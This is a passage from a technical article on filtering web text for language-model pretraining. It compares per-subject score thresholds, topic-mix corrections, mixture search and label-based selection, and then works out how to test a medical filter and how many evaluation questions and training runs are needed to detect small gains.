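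The separate thresholds add 60,000 clinical pages that score between 2.3 and 3, and remove 60,000 biomedical pages that score between 3 and 3.4. If doctors judged 40% of the added pages and 70% of the removed pages useful, the corpus would gain 24,000 useful clinical pages and lose 42,000 useful biomedical ones. That could still be worthwhile for a model that has to answer questions about patients.

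Separate thresholds for each subject do not change how pages rank within a subject. If the rubric undervalues case reports compared with other clinical pages, even the best case reports may still score below 2.3, and keeping them would require a different rubric or scorer.

Some developers already vary their thresholds by source. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model, lists starting cutoffs of 2.75 for general web pages, 1.75 for PDFs and 3.7 for mathematics. These cutoffs may not be comparable, because the sources may have different scorers. Reflection separated mathematics, code and science pages from the rest before filtering the data for its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a common set of mechanical rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in the technical web text that the company finally used. Reflection filtered the mathematics pages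 with separate rules and no quality classifier.

### Fixing the mix of topics and formats

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig and colleagues tested this kind of correction with 24 topics and 24 formats. They searched for the mix of topics and the mix of formats that best suited MMLU and HellaSwag together, then multiplied the shares. If science should make up 10% of the text and tutorials 20%, science tutorials get 2%. Within each of the 576 combinations, they took the highest-scoring pages until they had filled its share, so each combination had its own threshold. They trained models with one billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of each selection:

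| Text selection | Mean of nine tests | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6 | 30.3 | 57.5 |
| Chosen mix, random pages within it | 54.6 | 32.7 | 60.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu scores | 54.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 |
| Chosen mix and FineWeb-Edu scores | 56.2 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| DCLM scores | 55.1 | 33.4 | 59.0 |
| Chosen mix and DCLM scores | 56.1 | 33.8 | 63.1 |

With the corrected mix, FineWeb-Edu raised the HellaSwag score by five points instead of lowering it, and kept its MMLU gain. The search had targeted those two tests, but the average of the other seven also rose, from 56.8% to 58.4%. The table shows that, with the mix held constant, choosing pages by FineWeb-Edu score instead of at random added 1.6 points.

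Wettig and colleagues caution that their predicted mixes are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models. Their categories are also too broad for a specialist. Health is a single topic, so fixing its share doesn't prevent biomedical pages from displacing clinical ones.

In *QuaDMix*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used the search to choose the thresholds too. Their method sorts documents into 26 subject areas and ranks them within each area by a weighted combination of three filters' scores. The weights and threshold differ by subject, and the researchers chose them by training 3,000 tiny models on different settings. A 530-million-parameter model trained on the resulting selection averaged 39.0% on nine tests, compared with 37.4% when the text was selected by FineWeb-Edu's scores alone.

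Most of that gain seems to come from combining the filters. When Liu and colleagues used only FineWeb-Edu's scores in their method, it also averaged 37.4%. The two sets of results match in every group of tests, so they may be the same run reported twice. With only the DCLM classifier's scores, the method raised the average from 36.7% to 37.3%.

*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA paper, also found little benefit from selecting within groups, though it used importance sampling rather than an educational score. Selecting within each source instead of across the whole corpus raised the average from 54.44% to 54.71%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

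### Searching for a mixture

A developer can also divide a corpus without naming any subjects. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, did this at NVIDIA in three steps:

1. Group documents with similar embeddings into 1,000 clusters. Discard clusters that score poorly on measures including educational value, and merge the remaining 240 into about 20 groups.
2. Train small models on 64 different mixtures of these groups, and fit a program that predicts test results from the mixture.
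3. Use the predictions to pick 32 promising mixtures, train on those, refit the program, and repeat with 16 more.

They then took a one-billion-parameter model already trained on ten trillion tokens and trained it on 40 billion more. With the mixture from the search, the model averaged 60.4% on six tests, compared with 57.9% for random text and 59.4% for RegMix, the one-round search method that Wettig and colleagues adapted. Changing only the number of clusters produced averages from 59.9% to 60.6%, so the one-point lead over RegMix is uncertain.

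The same search can target one field. Diao and colleagues report a 5% improvement over random text when they searched for the best mixture for MMLU's social science questions. But such a search favors text that resembles the target test, which carries the risks seen with BETR. The first step also puts specialist text at risk because it discards whole clusters. If most case reports fell into one low-scoring cluster, no later mixture could include them.

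### Attaching labels instead of one score

*Essential-Web v1.0* lets users choose their own filter. Essential AI had Qwen2.5-32B label about 105 million web pages, trained a half-billion-parameter model on a sample of those labels, and used it to label 23.6 billion pages. Each page has twelve labels for attributes such as subject, type, reasoning, education level and technical correctness. Someone who wants chemistry lessons can select chemistry pages that show reasoning and aren't product listings, without training a new classifier.

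Essential AI tested several such selections on its 2.3-billion-parameter model. The first column of results is for general web text that had passed the DCLM filter:

| Tests | General text | Chosen by labels | Chosen by labels and DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (mean of five tests) | 37.2% | 37.0% | 40.4% |
| Science and engineering (MMLU) | 27.7% | 29.1% | 34.5% |
| Computer science (MMLU) | 32.0% | 29.0% | 47.0% |

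In medicine, the labels alone gave no benefit over good general text, even though the selection required reasoning and technical correctness; the gain appeared only with the DCLM filter. The 15-point gain in computer science is nearly four standard errors, but it can't all be attributed to the DCLM filter because that selection also had looser label conditions and added mathematics pages. On two code-writing tests, all the selections performed about equally well. These results support combining a subject label with a quality filter, but they don't show whether an educational score would work as well as the DCLM classifier.

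### Cheap checks before training

A developer can find some faults in a filter without training a language model. Essential AI tested its mathematics label on pages from 42 websites that people had judged to be almost entirely about mathematics. The label selected 98% of these pages while selecting only 0.5% of the whole corpus. A simple fastText classifier had to select 48% of the corpus to include as many of them.

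The same check would work for an educational filter. A developer could list trusted sites for treatment guidelines, case reports and patient advice, and measure what share of each site's pages passes. If 60% of the guidelines pass but only 5% of the case reports do, the developer knows to investigate how the filter scores case reports before paying for training.

For Beam, Reflection tested existing filters on a small set of pages picked to expose mistakes, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good page outscores a randomly chosen bad one. FineWeb-Edu's scorer got 0.52, barely better than chance, and the DCLM classifier got 0.65. On a more natural sample, FineWeb-Edu's scorer beat the DCLM classifier, 0.66 to 0.60.

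Reflection was testing for general quality, so these figures don't show that FineWeb-Edu's scorer is bad at rating educational value. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.95 on the natural sample, but it had been trained on ratings from the same judge that supplied the answers. The company therefore treated training runs as the main test. Models trained on text ranked by its classifier reached the same loss on web text with about a quarter less compute than models trained on text ranked by DCLM's. This result supports the ranking but provides little evidence about specialist knowledge.

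### A test for one field

To learn whether a filter improves medical knowledge, a developer could divide one medical corpus into the text that the filter keeps and the text that it rejects, and draw a random sample from the whole corpus. The developer would then train separate models on each. Every part of the test guards against a particular mistake:

| Part of the test | Mistake it guards against |
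|---|---|
| Random text from the same field | Crediting the filter with a gain that any medical text would give |
| Rejected text | Assuming that low-scoring text teaches nothing |
| Equal numbers of training tokens | Crediting the filter with the effect of longer training |
| Several runs on each text | Mistaking luck for a difference between texts |
| Two model sizes | Relying on a result that holds only for small models |
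| Questions written after the data were collected | Rewarding a filter for keeping leaked questions |
| Human audit of rejected documents | Missing useful text that the questions don't cover |

The three texts should also contain the same number of distinct tokens, so that no model repeats its text more often than the others. If the kept text has a different mix of biomedical and clinical pages from the random sample, the developer could add a second random sample that matches the kept text's mix. If training on the kept text still gives better results than training on this second sample, the difference must come from something other than the mix.

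Training on the rejected text makes a small effect easier to detect. Suppose the filter keeps a share k of the corpus, and a model's score on mixed text lies proportionally between its scores on the kept and rejected text. Then:

kept − random = (1 − k) × (kept − rejected)

If a medical filter keeps 75% of the text, and a model trained on the kept text scores four points higher than one trained on the rejected text, the filter's practical benefit over random text would be about one point. This estimate roughly assumes that scores change in proportion to the share of kept text in the training data. The smaller gap may partly explain the small differences in Biomed-Enriched, which included no model trained on rejected paragraphs.

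The two model sizes shouldn't both be tiny, because Reflection found little useful signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. A developer might use models with one billion and seven billion parameters, and check whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size.

The test questions should cover the whole field, including patient cases and rare facts, and their writers shouldn't see which pages passed the filter. They should cover only knowledge that was available when the text was collected, because no filter can supply later discoveries. They should also be newly worded because, as Nait Saada and colleagues report, commonly used quality classifiers tend to favour text that resembles benchmark datasets. Some should have no answer options, so that a model can't score higher on them merely by getting better at choosing letters.

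For the audit, the developer would sample rejected documents separately by subject and source. *CuraWeb* (2026) uses a simpler method, comparing the subjects in a corpus before filtering, after filtering and among the removed documents. A classifier for templated pages removed mainly advertising, while mechanical rules removed text fairly evenly across subjects. Subject counts can show an imbalance, but clinicians would have to read the pages to judge whether the loss matters. They should read kept and rejected pages shuffled together, without seeing the scores.

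If clinicians found 20 useful pages among 200 rejected ones on a subject, they would estimate that 10% of all the rejected pages on it were useful, give or take about four percentage points. If the filter had rejected 900,000 pages on that subject, it would have discarded roughly 50,000 to 130,000 useful ones.

### How many questions does a one-point gain need?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions. With one answer from each model to each question, it becomes:

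n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

δ is the gain to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on a question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Aiming only for two standard errors would need about half as many questions, but a real gain would then fall short of the target about half the time.

V depends on how similarly the models answer. If both are right about half the time and their answers are independent, V is 0.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. At 50% accuracy that gives 0.25:

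| Similarity of the two models' answers | V | Questions for one point | Questions for two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 39,200 | 9,800 |
| Wang's rule of thumb | 0.25 | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| Exactly one model right on 10% of questions | 0.10 | 7,800 | 2,000 |

MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA together have 5,956 questions, enough to detect a gain of about 1.8 points under Wang's rule. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. Detecting a four-point gap between kept and rejected text would take only about 1,200 questions.

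The questions also have to be independent. A developer learns less from ten questions about one patient than from ten about different patients. In one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so a test would need nine times as many questions for the same precision.

A developer needs both enough training runs and enough test questions, because adding more of one doesn't reduce the chance variation from the other. Suppose chance raises or lowers a model's whole score by 0.4 points from run to run. With r runs on each text, this adds a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/r) to the gap. Detecting a one-point gain requires a total standard error of at most 0.36 points, and three runs on each text already give 0.33, which leaves almost no room for uncertainty from the questions. With ten runs on each text, about 26,000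 questions would be enough to detect that gain. A developer who can accept missing gains smaller than two points could use three runs on each text and about 6,200 questions.
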